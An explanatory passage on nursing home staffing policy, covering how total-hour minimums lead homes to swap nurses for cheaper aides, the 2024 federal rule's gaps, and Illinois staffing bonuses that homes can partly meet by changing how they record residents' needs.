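A minimum for total hours gives homes a reason to hire the cheapest staff who count. Suppose the home in the example is at 3.2 hours per resident per day, and a licensed practical nurse costs $35 an hour and an aide $20. If it replaces 20 nurse hours a day with 30 aide hours, its daily total rises from 320 hours to 330. It now meets the minimum of 3.3 and saves $100 a day, but residents get 20 fewer hours a day from nurses.

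In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2015), Min Chen and David Grabowski studied state minimums in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5 percent on average, but the share worked by nurses rather than aides fell. Homes also cut indirect care staff, whose hours didn't count toward the minimums. Serious inspection findings still became less common, so the extra hours seem to have helped despite the change in staff mix.

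Separate minimums for each group can prevent such replacements, but only for the groups they cover. The 2024 federal rule set no separate minimum for licensed practical nurses. The Economic Policy Institute explains that when CMS proposed the rule, it relied on a study in which these nurses' hours appeared to have no effect on quality ratings.

*Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* reports that homes in the lowest band of Medicaid payment rates averaged 0.46 hours from registered nurses, 0.84 from licensed practical nurses and 2.14 from aides. Under the rule, a home with these figures would have had to raise registered-nurse hours to 0.55 and aide hours to 2.45. It could then have cut licensed-practical-nurse hours by 43 percent, from 0.84 to 0.48, and still reached the required total of 3.48. If the study was right about how licensed practical nurses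 affect quality, this cut would do little harm. If they contribute something the study missed, the rule would have encouraged homes to cut it.

A state can also reward staffing instead of requiring it. Illinois introduced bonuses based on a home's staffing relative to its residents' needs. Staffing rose, and hospital admissions within 90 days fell by about 4 percent relative to other states, according to HealthDay's *Policy incentivizing high staffing of nursing homes may improve patient health*. Residents also appeared to become more independent in everyday tasks, but this may partly reflect a change in how homes recorded their needs. If a home provides 3.2 hours of care and its residents' recorded needs call for 3.5, it meets 91 percent of the target. If it records them as needing only 3.2, it reaches 100 percent without adding staff.
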